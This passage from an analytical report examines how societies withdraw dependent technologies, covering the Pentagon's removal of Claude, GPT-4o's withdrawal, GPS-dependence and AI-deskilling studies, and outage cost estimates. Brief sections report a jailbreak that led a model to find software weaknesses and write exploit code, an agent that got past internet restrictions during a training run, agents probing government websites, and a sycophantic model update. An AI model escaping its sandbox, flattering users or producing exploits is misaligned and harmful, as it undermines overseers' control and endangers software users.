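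Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had warned that Claude couldn't be removed like a desktop program (The Hans India, *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*). The deadline passed, and on 10 September he told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that everything on Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but several people familiar with the matter said that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Some of them described Claude's role in Maven in ways that are hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that the work there had moved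 months earlier.

By the department's own account, removal took 220 days from Hegseth's announcement and ran about a month late. In November Michael said on television that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refuses to allow, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His statement doesn't rule out other uses, so the removal may still have been incomplete.

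Seven months is still much less than predicted. In March one contractor told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The department may have hurried the certification, or people who have put a lot of work into a system may overestimate how hard it is to remove. Either way, ministers have reason to be a little wary of removal estimates from the people who installed a system.

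It's less clear how much the switch disrupted work. Michael said it had "been great", and that soldiers liked the newest ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had pushed for the change and had reason to speak well of it. A Pentagon official who pays for a personal Claude account told Vincent that 20 minutes' work at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the lack of access for AI agents on the military's platform, so the comparison is mostly between two set-ups and provides little evidence about which model is better.

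Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whichever company made it. On classified networks the Pentagon had no second supplier ready when it gave the order, and it had to bring in OpenAI, Google and xAI during the phase-out. In a brief to the appeals court, 17 former national security officials complained that Hegseth had announced his decision before the department had completed the required review, which includes considering the alternatives (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). If they are right, nobody had worked out $F$ before the Pentagon decided to switch off the model.

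The Pentagon removed one company's AI from its systems during a war, but it did not try to remove AI altogether. One official told Vincent that staff may no longer bring in work they haven't run through AI at least once. If people in that office lose the ability to do the work without it, the next removal will again need a rival model to replace the old one.

### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, until then the default model, from the ChatGPT app the same day. Some users were fond of the old model and, unlike soldiers, were under no orders to use a different one. Users complained so loudly that within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It returned within a week, and Altman conceded that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake.

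OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify the product, without claiming that it was faulty. In April 2025, however, the company had rolled back an update after a few days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Critics thought the model stayed too agreeable after the rollback, and families of people who died by suicide have since sued OpenAI over conversations with it.

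Attachment to a chatbot is a difficult form of dependence because the fault may also be what attracts the user. A driver whose navigation app sends them down a flooded lane has good reason to give it up, but someone who spends their evenings with a chatbot that agrees with everything may not want it fixed. The people most affected by the fault may then protest hardest against its removal, and they may not leave a bad service on their own.

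Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found that some people had lost a model they had built their work around, while others had lost something they thought of as a companion. In Lai's account, these complaints became a protest largely because OpenAI had given people no choice. The posts can't show how widespread the attachment was, because people who didn't care had no reason to post.

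OpenAI tried again to withdraw GPT-4o in 2026. On 29 January it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, adding that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. People protested again, but this time the company went ahead. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, so its share among them must have been higher. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so even 0.1% would be hundreds of thousands of people.

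The two attempts suggest that withdrawing a model is much easier when users get advance warning and a period with both the old and new models. In August users lost the old model before they had tried the new one, whereas by February they had had six months with both. The second attempt was easier partly because most people had already chosen to stop using the old model. This approach would not help a minister who had to shut down a dangerous system within days.

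### Models withdrawn almost at once

The US government stopped Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Anthropic had released it on Tuesday 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the company received an order barring foreign nationals from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

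The order didn't apply to American citizens, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched the models off for everyone. Similarly, an attempt to cut off a navigation app for the public but not for ambulance crews could cut off both if the provider couldn't tell them apart.

The reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that older and weaker models could do the same and that the technique exposed nothing especially dangerous, a conclusion in which the company had an interest. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses more harmless requests. The government lifted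 the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls its return the start of a "fragile truce".

Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes a statement in which Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure describes how many people could use the model, and the number who had come to rely on it by Friday evening must have been far smaller. Most people coped by using another model from the same company. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reports that new conversations went to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, while open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error. Software that called the model stopped working until its developers switched it to another one. In the same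 report, a British minister raises the question of technological sovereignty, since an order from Washington had cut off customers in Britain too.

The suspension was easy largely because so little depended on Fable 5 yet. Three days was too short for users to forget how to work with Opus 4.8. Acting that early meant acting on weak evidence of danger, much as Collingridge would have predicted. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. An order covering every Claude model after several years of use would have been a far better test of whether a society can disconnect from AI it relies on.

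In September 2026, OpenAI chose to pause work on some of its own models. During a training run on 20 September, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) got past the company's internet restrictions and put questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped the run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, so the pause as worded could have affected customers as well as researchers. The Associated Press and others reported it as a pause in training and connected it with earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

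Pausing only training resembles the halt in development that Barnett describes, which lets people keep the services they already use. In this episode, the company also stopped within days of noticing a fault, without waiting for a government order.

### The cases side by side

| System | Who decided | From knowing to deciding | From deciding to removal | Fallback | Who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
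| Horizon | The Post Office | About 12 years from the first press reports | About 9 years, if it goes by 2030 | None ready; the first replacement failed | The Post Office itself, until 2019 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Aviation regulators | 4½ months from the first crash, 3 days from the second | Hours | Other aircraft | Boeing, and briefly the FAA |
| A-level grading model | The British government | 4 days from the results | Days | Teachers' grades | Ministers, briefly |
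| Robodebt | The Australian government | About 5 years from the first legal warning | Almost at once, for new debts | Checking payslips by hand | Ministers and senior officials |
| Claude at the Pentagon | The defense secretary | Under 2 months from the new contract policy | Just over 7 months | Rival AI models, brought in during the phase-out | Users, contractors, Anthropic |
| GPT-4o (2026) | OpenAI | No fault given as the reason | 15 days | Newer models | Attached users |
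| Claude Fable 5 | The US government | 3 days at most | Hours | Older Claude models | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's tool-use pause | OpenAI | Days | Not clear | Not needed for training | Nobody prominent |

Removal took hours or days when people already had a fallback, such as other planes, teachers' grades or the previous month's model, and months or years when they had to find a replacement first. These eight cases were picked because they are well known, so they can't prove a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect from the switch-off condition.

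The delay before the decision to withdraw a system follows a different pattern. Australia could have gone back to using payslips at any time during robodebt, and airlines had spare planes in November 2018 as well as in March 2019. The people in charge were slow to act because they denied the fault or underestimated it. At the Post Office and in Canberra, they had also staked their reputations on the systems, and acted only when judges made them. A minister has less reputation at stake in someone else's navigation app, unless the government has been recommending it.

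All of these cases ended in a withdrawal or a planned date for one, so they are a biased sample. If officials decide they can't do without a faulty system and say nothing, there is no cancellation for Redden or Johnson to find. Horizon would have been missing from any such list for its first twenty years. Some of the easiest withdrawals are also missing, because rollbacks of bad updates rarely make the news. A better study would start from faults instead of cancellations. It could take every audit over some period that found an important public system unreliable, and count how many of those systems were still running five years later.

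## Experiments and surveys on users who go without

Few of the organisations that withdrew a system measured how well people worked without it, but psychologists and economists have studied the loss of a tool on a smaller scale. They test people without a tool they normally use, ask how much they would need to be paid to give it up, or pay them to try an alternative. In nearly all of these studies, everyone else keeps the tool.

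### How to test a sense of direction

People navigate in two ways. They can learn where places lie in relation to landmarks, which gives them a mental map that still works when they approach from a new direction. This relies on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that also handles memories of events. Or they can learn a series of responses, such as turning left at the church. Following an app's instructions is more like the second, so people who always use an app may get out of practice at making mental maps.

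In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 adults, aged 28 on average, who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. Interviewers estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use. The drivers then explored two virtual mazes without a navigation aid.

In one maze, 12 paths lead out from a central platform into a landscape with pyramids, trees and a pond. The driver faces two neighbouring paths at a time and has to learn which one leads to an object. The experimenters then pair the paths differently. Drivers who learned that the object lies slightly to the right of the pyramids still find it, but those who learned to go left when they see the pyramids may now take the wrong path. The other maze has eight paths, and drivers draw a map of it afterwards.

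Drivers with more hours of GPS use did slightly worse. Hours of use had a correlation of −0.22 with their score the first time they saw the new pairs, −0.22 with the quality of their maps and −0.26 with the number of landmarks they noticed. Squaring these correlations shows that GPS use shared at most 7% of its variation with any of the three measures. Heavy users learned both mazes about as quickly as everyone else.

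The correlations don't show whether GPS weakens spatial memory or people with weak spatial memory use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against the second explanation because GPS hours had almost no correlation with how drivers rated their own sense of direction. But those ratings didn't predict any result in the eight-path maze, and drivers who rated themselves highly did worse on the new pairs in the other maze. So someone could have a poor spatial memory, rely on GPS because of it and still think their sense of direction was average.

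About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on their second attempt at the new pairs (correlation −0.68) and on map drawing (−0.52). These correlations are large but very uncertain, because they come from only 13 people. The confidence interval for the −0.68 correlation runs from −0.91 to −0.10, and the correlation for the first attempt at the new pairs was 0.05.

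Across both parts of the study, Dahmani and Bohbot report 55 correlations between GPS habits and navigation, of which 16 were statistically significant. That is more than chance would normally produce, though many of the measures overlap. They say their resampling method corrects for making so many comparisons, but resampling each correlation separately doesn't do that. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the 13 retested participants. Park and colleagues nevertheless used the −0.68 correlation to estimate how fast GPS users lose skill.

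### What later studies found

Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, combined 81 results from 18 studies.

| What the studies measured | Correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a place, such as pointing to landmarks or drawing a map | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding, meaning choosing and following a route | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

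The first two relationships are small, and the third could be harmful or helpful. Of the 23 studies in the wider review, 16 had a moderate or high risk of bias.

Wayfinding is the skill a driver would need most after a disconnection, but most wayfinding experiments let people use GPS during the test. They compare GPS with a map, a compass or a stranger's directions, so they don't measure what people can do once the GPS is gone. Only one experiment tested wayfinding before and after a period of GPS use. It found no effect, but it had a high risk of bias.

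Other studies have produced conflicting results. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) found that people who depended more on GPS navigated worse. Yavuz told PsyPost that a study of mainly young American adults had found no link between GPS use and skill at finding new places with a map. That map task is closer to what a lorry driver with an atlas would have to do. Both studies measured people at a single time, so neither can separate cause from effect.

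Age may explain some of the disagreement. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) found that older people who relied more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on navigation tests. One suggested explanation is that they had learned to navigate before GPS became common. He, Protzko and colleagues (2021), in *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?*, surveyed 1,065 adults and found results consistent with younger people failing to develop navigation skills, though the survey relied on self-ratings. If both explanations are right, a country's navigation skill could decline as older drivers retire, even if no driver lost skill, and younger drivers would have to learn to navigate for the first time after a disconnection.

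People learn something about a place while using a navigation app. In *The development of landmark, route, and survey knowledge*, Ying, Hilton and colleagues (2025) had 45 people follow a route through an unfamiliar part of Zurich with a mobile map on three days within a week. They remembered the right action at 54% of landmarks after the first walk and 67% after the third, compared with 33% for guessing. Their average error in pointing to landmarks fell from 51 to 39 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. So a commuter who has driven the same way with the app for a year can probably manage without it. The experiment overstates how easily people normally learn, though, because the walkers knew they would be tested and had to find their own way back each time.

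*Habitual Use of Navigation Systems Impairs Spatial Learning Depending on Navigation Strategy* (Ying, Hilton and Fabrikant, 2026) appears to use the same walks to compare heavy and light users of navigation apps. Heavy users learned less about the layout of the area, but only on the route they walked with the mobile map. When they followed an experimenter without a map, habitual use made no clear difference. That result is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to take the app away, but 45 people is a small sample to divide in this way.

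Together, these studies suggest that using a navigation app causes at most a small loss of spatial memory. If a minister switched off the app, drivers would miss its directions and traffic data far more than any skill they had lost by using it. The effect could be larger for people who have never driven without the app, but researchers know much less about them.

### Practice

Practice can improve navigation, even late in life. Marquardt, Vockert and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal vascularization is associated with greater efficiency*, had 38 healthy people aged 62 to 84 train for three weeks by finding places on a medical campus in Magdeburg, Germany. They became better at pointing to places and drawing maps. Another 20 people, who walked just as far without navigating, didn't improve.

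*The impact of a smartphone‐assisted real‐world wayfinding training on spatial memory performance* (Marquardt, Kuehn and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot with eight people and gives more detail about the sessions. The app showed the destinations on a map, then hid the map as people walked. They could reopen it, but did so less often as the training went on. A navigation company could offer similar training to drivers who wanted to keep in practice.

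However, the pointing test used a virtual copy of the same campus, so some or perhaps most of the improvement may be knowledge of that campus, which wouldn't help in another town. The participants also weren't heavy GPS users trying to regain a skill they had lost. Nobody seems to have tested whether such users can regain it, although the experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take the app from a few hundred people who always use it and test them in unfamiliar places every week for three months.

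### Pupils who lost the chatbot

Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on AI assistants (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics. Some had only their notes and textbook, some had a chatbot running on GPT-4, and some had a version that gave hints prepared by teachers and avoided giving away the answer. Everyone then sat an exam without AI.

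During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised pupils' scores by 48% and the hint-giving version raised them by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while pupils who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, so a society might not notice this sort of dependence until the tool was gone.

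The experiment assigned the tools at random, so it is much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation among drivers. But it covers one school, the exam came straight after practice, and the early model it used got only about half the practice problems right, so some pupils may have learned mistakes. The pupils also failed to pick up a new skill rather than losing one they already had, so they are more like a courier who starts work with an app than a taxi driver who has stopped using a street atlas.

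A newer experiment found the opposite overall effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on a test without it straight afterwards, and still did somewhat better a week later. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor, but faded for those who had it write for them. If students chose how to use it, the tutor group may have been keener to learn. Even so, the contrast fits the Turkish results, where the version that withheld answers did no harm.

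Students outside experiments seem to be practising less. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) used records from ALEKS, a mathematics learning program sold by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to give to one. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, learning time on the word problems fell by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% in high schools and 9% in middle schools, with no detectable change among fifth graders, the youngest group. A general loss of interest in mathematics is an unlikely explanation, because the results differed between the two kinds of problem. Less time doesn't always mean less learning, though, since a good explanation can help a student understand a problem faster.

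### Doctors with and without AI

The best-known evidence of experts losing a skill through using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors judge one another partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the main figures. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without it in the three months afterwards. The confidence interval for the fall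 is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors in this study still had the AI software and used it for other patients during the same months, though news reports often described the study as one of doctors whose AI had been taken away. The study therefore shows what happens when people switch back and forth, like drivers who use a navigation app for only some journeys, whereas a disconnection would leave them without it every day.

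According to the review, the doctors weren't randomly assigned to the before and after periods, so a change in the patients or the season could explain the result. A heavier workload could also explain it, since tired doctors might miss more adenomas whether or not AI had affected their skill. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, noted that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

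*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI software, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
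|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill in Poland may disappear once doctors work without AI all the time, in which case disconnection would itself restore the skill.

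The trial leaves considerable doubt, however. The experienced doctors found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it, in which case they had little skill to lose by using it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and a year or more of extra practice could have hidden some loss. Three of them did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last period. The experienced group's results are also statistically consistent with a fall from about 28% to 23%, close to the size of the Polish result.

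Two other studies also found no harm from AI. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues found that detection without the software held up over three years of its use, though doctors may have improved over that time anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors in Kraków who had trained with or without AI, and reported that those who had trained with it did better in later examinations. These studies are also small. The earlier Polish result is worrying, but the evidence so far does not justify assuming that experts permanently lose their skill after a few months with AI.

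### The price of going without

Skill tests leave out most of what a person would lose, since even a skilled navigator can't see a traffic jam ten miles ahead. Economists try to measure the whole loss in money. Google Maps is free, so they can't use its price. Instead, they ask about willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up the service.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, offered each person one sum and asked whether they would rather have the money or the service. By varying the sum from person to person, they could work out the amount at which half of people would take the money. In 2017, American users' median values for a year without various services were:

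| What people would give up for a year | Median payment |
|---|---|
| All search engines | $17,530 |
| All email | $8,414 |
| All digital maps | $3,648 |
| All social media | $322 |

Respondents valued maps far less than search, but $10 a day is still a lot for a free service. The questions were hypothetical, and respondents didn't have to give up any service for a year. The three largest figures add up to $29,592, about the median American's yearly income at the time. People can ask for more money than they could afford to pay, so these amounts don't measure what users would pay to get a service back.

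The team also ran a laboratory study in the Netherlands in which students could actually have to give up a service for a month in exchange for money. Their median value for digital maps was about €59 a month, far below the American figure, which works out to roughly $300 a month. Dutch students probably cycle more than they drive, and a month is easier to plan around than a year, so the difference can't all be due to only one of the choices being real.

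These figures are for losing *all* digital maps. A person who lost only Google Maps could use Apple Maps instead and would presumably accept much less. *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (2023), a later study by Brynjolfsson, Collis and others, surveyed about 40,000 people in 13 countries about ten services by brand, including Google Maps. Asking by brand is more useful to a minister considering withdrawing one provider. The study estimated the combined value of the ten services at more than $2.5 trillion a year.

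In August 2025, Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Wall Street Journal* that users wanted about $98 to go without generative AI for a month. Multiplying that by 12 months and 82 million American users gives their total of $97 billion for 2024. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the value to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026. The total can rise because there are more users as well as because people depend on AI more. Good rival chatbots don't reduce it, because the survey question is about giving up all of them.

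### Why the total is misleading

Each person answers on the assumption that everyone else keeps the service, so multiplying one person's answer by the number of users doesn't give the total loss from switching it off. In the terms of the earlier switch-off condition, the answer measures $V - F_1$, where $F_1$ is the value of the fallback when only one person goes without the service. In a disconnection, each user loses $V - F_N$, where $F_N$ is the value of the fallback when all $N$ users need it at once.

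The two can differ in either direction. Suppose the app is worth 10 a day both to a tourist and to a courier.

| | Fallback when alone | Loss when alone | Fallback when everyone is without | Loss when everyone is without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Courier | 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

A tourist who loses a navigation app can rely on a friend or a taxi driver with a map, but this fallback gets worse if they lose the app too. A courier is better off when everyone loses the app than when only they do, because no faster rivals are left to take the work. Adding up people's answers about losing the app individually would therefore understate the tourist's loss in a general shutdown and overstate the courier's.

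The sum also leaves out effects on people who don't use the app, such as the loss to a shop that gets its deliveries late or the gain to a village that no longer gets diverted traffic. It also misses most of how people would adapt to a long shutdown, since a volunteer who expects the app back in a month has little reason to adapt.

### Wanting everyone to leave

Social media can be valuable to each user while others stay on it, yet leave users worse off overall. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues (2023) offered more than 1,000 American college students money to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. If other students stayed on, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram.

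The students then considered a plan under which everyone taking part at their university, including themselves, would deactivate. On average, users would *pay* $28 for this to happen with TikTok and $10 with Instagram. For a hundred TikTok users, the individual answers add up to a loss of $5,900 from deactivating, while the answers about the joint plan add up to a gain of $2,800.

Many students evidently used the apps because they didn't want to miss what others were doing, and would have been happier if nobody used them. As in the earlier example of two map apps, no student could bring this about by quitting alone, but an authority could do so by switching the apps off for everyone.

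Map apps don't seem to create the same trap. The study included them as a comparison, and students still valued them when everyone would lose access. This makes sense, because being the only person without directions is no worse socially than being one of many. The result suggests that people would object more to losing maps than to losing TikTok, and that their objections would be more justified.

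The students' answers about the joint plan also have limits. The plan covered only four weeks, and their friends at other universities would have stayed on the apps. A student might also welcome a month's break that everyone shares but still vote against a permanent ban.

### Trying something else

People can also stay with a service because they have never properly tried the alternative. Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues (2025) tested this in an experiment with 2,354 Americans who used search engines on desktop computers, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. Most used Google, and the alternative was Microsoft's Bing.

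In one experiment, requiring Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. Most still chose Google, although switching takes only a few clicks and they had to make a choice anyway. The researchers paid another group to use Bing for two weeks. After the payments ended, 33% of that group preferred to keep using Bing, and the group's opinion of it had improved overall.

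The team also paid some users to let it change their default search engine to Bing. They could change it back whenever they liked, but many didn't, apparently because they weren't paying attention. This inertia would help a government that moved people to another map app, since some would stay without ever deciding to, but it also keeps people on a faulty app after a warning.

A third of users changed their minds after two weeks, which is a large share, but two thirds still preferred Google. Some may have had good reasons, such as better results for the searches they did most. The researchers' model predicts that Bing's market share would rise by 15 percentage points if users had accurate beliefs about it and nothing discouraged them from switching, but Google would still be well ahead.

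The lock-in here differs from TikTok's. A student who leaves TikTok alone misses out until her friends leave too, so they need to coordinate. Someone who switches to Bing gets the same search results whatever their friends use, and only needs a reason to try it. For a drivers' map app, a trial probably matters more than coordination, at least where the rival already has enough users for good traffic data. A government worried about relying on one provider could encourage people to use another for a couple of weeks while both still worked. Just advising them to consider alternatives would probably do very little.

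Allcott and colleagues also used Microsoft's search records to estimate how market shares would change if Google shared its data on searches and clicks, and they expected only a small effect. Live traffic data could be different, because drivers need to know about jams from the last few minutes. But the result is a reason to doubt that sharing data would reduce every kind of lock-in.

### Everyone else still has it

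These experiments make going without a tool look easier than it would be in a disconnection, because people outside them still have it. Google kept working for everyone outside the Bing experiment, and the Turkish pupils sat their exam in a country that still had chatbots. A volunteer who gives up map apps can still be driven by someone who uses one, order from a shop whose couriers use one, and phone a taxi firm that dispatches its cars by software.

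The volunteers may also be unusual. A courier who would lose his job without the app is unlikely to sign up for a study that might take it away, and if he does, he will ask for more money than the researchers can offer. Researchers can include him in a survey with hypothetical questions, but they can't observe what he would do.

On the other hand, society doesn't adapt when only a few hundred people go without a system. Moscow's taxi firms brought in extra dispatchers during the shutdown because all their customers had lost the app at once. They wouldn't have done so for one student who had given up her maps for a month.

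## Estimates of a long loss and preparations for it

No country has lost its navigation services for months, so the cost of such a loss has to be estimated. The main estimates concern satellite positioning, which map apps depend on. Losing it would do much wider damage than withdrawing an app, because ships and farm machinery also use the signals, and phone networks use them to keep time.

### Thirty days without GPS

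*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a report for NIST, the US standards institute, estimates that a GPS outage would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. The Department of Commerce chose a hypothetical outage of 30 days, and the researchers assumed that the Russian, European and Chinese satellites would fail too. They interviewed nearly 200 specialists, surveyed smartphone users and land surveyors, and calculated a loss for each industry.

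| Sector | Loss over 30 days |
|---|---|
| Shipping, ports, fishing and boating | $10.4 billion |
| Telecommunications | $9.8 billion |
| Tracking and routing of commercial vehicles | $4.1 billion |
| Phone navigation and other location services | $2.9 billion |
| Oil, gas and mining | $2.5 billion |
| Surveying and electricity | $0.6 billion |
| Total | $30.3 billion |

O'Connor and colleagues estimate that a GPS outage could cost $16–35 billion, excluding farming losses. An outage in April or May, when farmers use GPS for planting, could add another $15.1 billion. The researchers ask readers to treat the total as a rough order of magnitude.

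Only about $7 billion of that total, or $230 million a day, concerns commercial vehicles and phones. This daily figure is a rough guide to what the United States might lose by withdrawing every navigation app, but a better one than $1 billion.

Shipping is an example of how a society can become dependent on a technology that hardly helped it. O'Connor and colleagues also estimated how much each industry had benefited from GPS since the 1980s, compared with the technology it would otherwise have used. The benefit to shipping was negligible because mariners already had other methods, including Loran, which used radio masts on land. The United States then switched off Loran because GPS had made it seem unnecessary, and losing GPS would now cost the industry over $10 billion in a month. In the switch-off condition, GPS barely raised $V$, but the loss of Loran drastically reduced $F$.

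### One figure recalculated

The estimate for phones depends heavily on what people would do instead. Users in the survey said they would pay an average of $8.11 to avoid losing turn-by-turn directions for a month, which comes to $1.83 billion for 226 million users. O'Connor and colleagues add $457 million for the wider benefits of efficient driving, mainly cleaner air, and assume that all of these benefits would disappear.

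The estimate assumes that drivers have no fallback, but it counts only half the value of other location services as lost, because an app that shows the local weather, for example, could ask for a postcode instead. These services are worth $5.06 a month to each user, and losing half that value adds $571 million to the estimated loss.

If drivers lose a share $f$ of the value of navigation, the sector's loss in billions of dollars is roughly

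$$2.29f + 0.57.$$

The survey also asked how much people would want to be *paid* to go without directions for a month, and the average was $98.35. O'Connor and colleagues used the lower figure to be cautious. The table shows the results with both figures.

| How much of navigation's value drivers lose | Loss at $8.11 a month | Loss at $98.35 a month |
|---|---|---|
| All of it for 30 days | $2.9 billion | $28.6 billion |
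| All of it for a week, then half | $2.0 billion | $19.9 billion |
| Half throughout | $1.7 billion | $17.3 billion |
| A quarter throughout | $1.1 billion | $11.6 billion |

The second column of losses uses the matching survey answer for other location services. Using the highest figure in that column would make the national total about $56 billion instead of $30 billion. Each average for navigation comes from only about 140 people, whose answers varied enormously. The same survey could therefore support an estimate of $1 billion or nearly $30 billion, depending on which question is used and how well drivers would manage.

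The team did ask about the fallback for surveyors. The experts called a 30-day loss of GPS "catastrophic" and "chaotic", and worried that younger surveyors didn't know the older methods. But only 7.8% of the surveyors who answered a questionnaire thought they would have to stop work, and only 0.4% said they didn't know how to survey without GPS. They expected a typical job to take 69% longer. Nobody tested how well the surveyors could work without GPS, so the experts may have underestimated their ability or the surveyors may have overestimated it.

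### A week without satellites in Britain

*The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023) estimates that losing all satellite navigation would cost Britain £1.42 billion for a single day and £7.64 billion for a week. The daily figure is higher than the estimate for the United States, although Britain has a fifth of the population. The consultancy London Economics did the study for the UK Space Agency in 2021.

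Emergency services, roads and shipping account for 87.6% of the weekly loss. Emergency services account for £3.5 billion of it, because control rooms would have trouble locating callers and tracking their own vehicles. O'Connor and colleagues expected similar problems in America but couldn't estimate their cost, which explains much of the difference between the totals. Turning off a consumer map app would leave these systems working.

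The British figures show the same contrast as those for American shipping. Automatic tracking of emergency vehicles and staff is worth £110 million a year compared with a world that had never had satellite navigation. Losing it for one week would cost £1.97 billion, or almost 18 years of that benefit. The emergency services would have built another system if the satellites had never existed, but they have not built one, and a week is too short to do so.

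The two studies also estimate the cost to drivers very differently. For navigation and commercial fleets together, the American estimate works out to about 66 cents a day per resident and the British one to about $4.50. O'Connor and colleagues mostly count the time and fuel that navigation normally saves. Flytkjær and Sabri expect lost and hesitant drivers to also slow everyone else, including people who don't use navigation. Nobody has checked either approach against a real national outage.

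An earlier version, London Economics' *Economic impact to the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2017), put the loss from a five-day outage at £5.2 billion. According to GeoConnexion, £1.7 billion of that was lost output and £3.5 billion was lost benefit to users, most of which would not appear in national accounts. The estimated loss from road navigation was 15.6% lower in the later study, even though the assumed outage was seven days instead of five, so the loss per day fell by about 40%. Flytkjær and Sabri attribute the fall to drivers switching from built-in satnavs to smartphones, which can also estimate their position from Wi-Fi hotspots and mobile masts.

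This suggests that O'Connor and colleagues were too pessimistic in giving drivers no fallback. But the phone's alternative needs working masts, and in the American study, mobile networks deteriorate badly as their clocks drift apart. The British study includes no loss from mobile networks. Both could be right, because clocks that stay accurate enough for a week may not do so for a month. However, Flytkjær and Sabri assumed, without examining the networks afresh, that a sector able to survive five days, according to the 2017 study, could survive seven.

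They also assume that existing backups work as planned, and they accept what their interviewees told them, which they admit could make the results too optimistic. But their introduction quotes a 2011 finding by the Royal Academy of Engineering that backups are "often absent, inadequately exercised or inadequately maintained".

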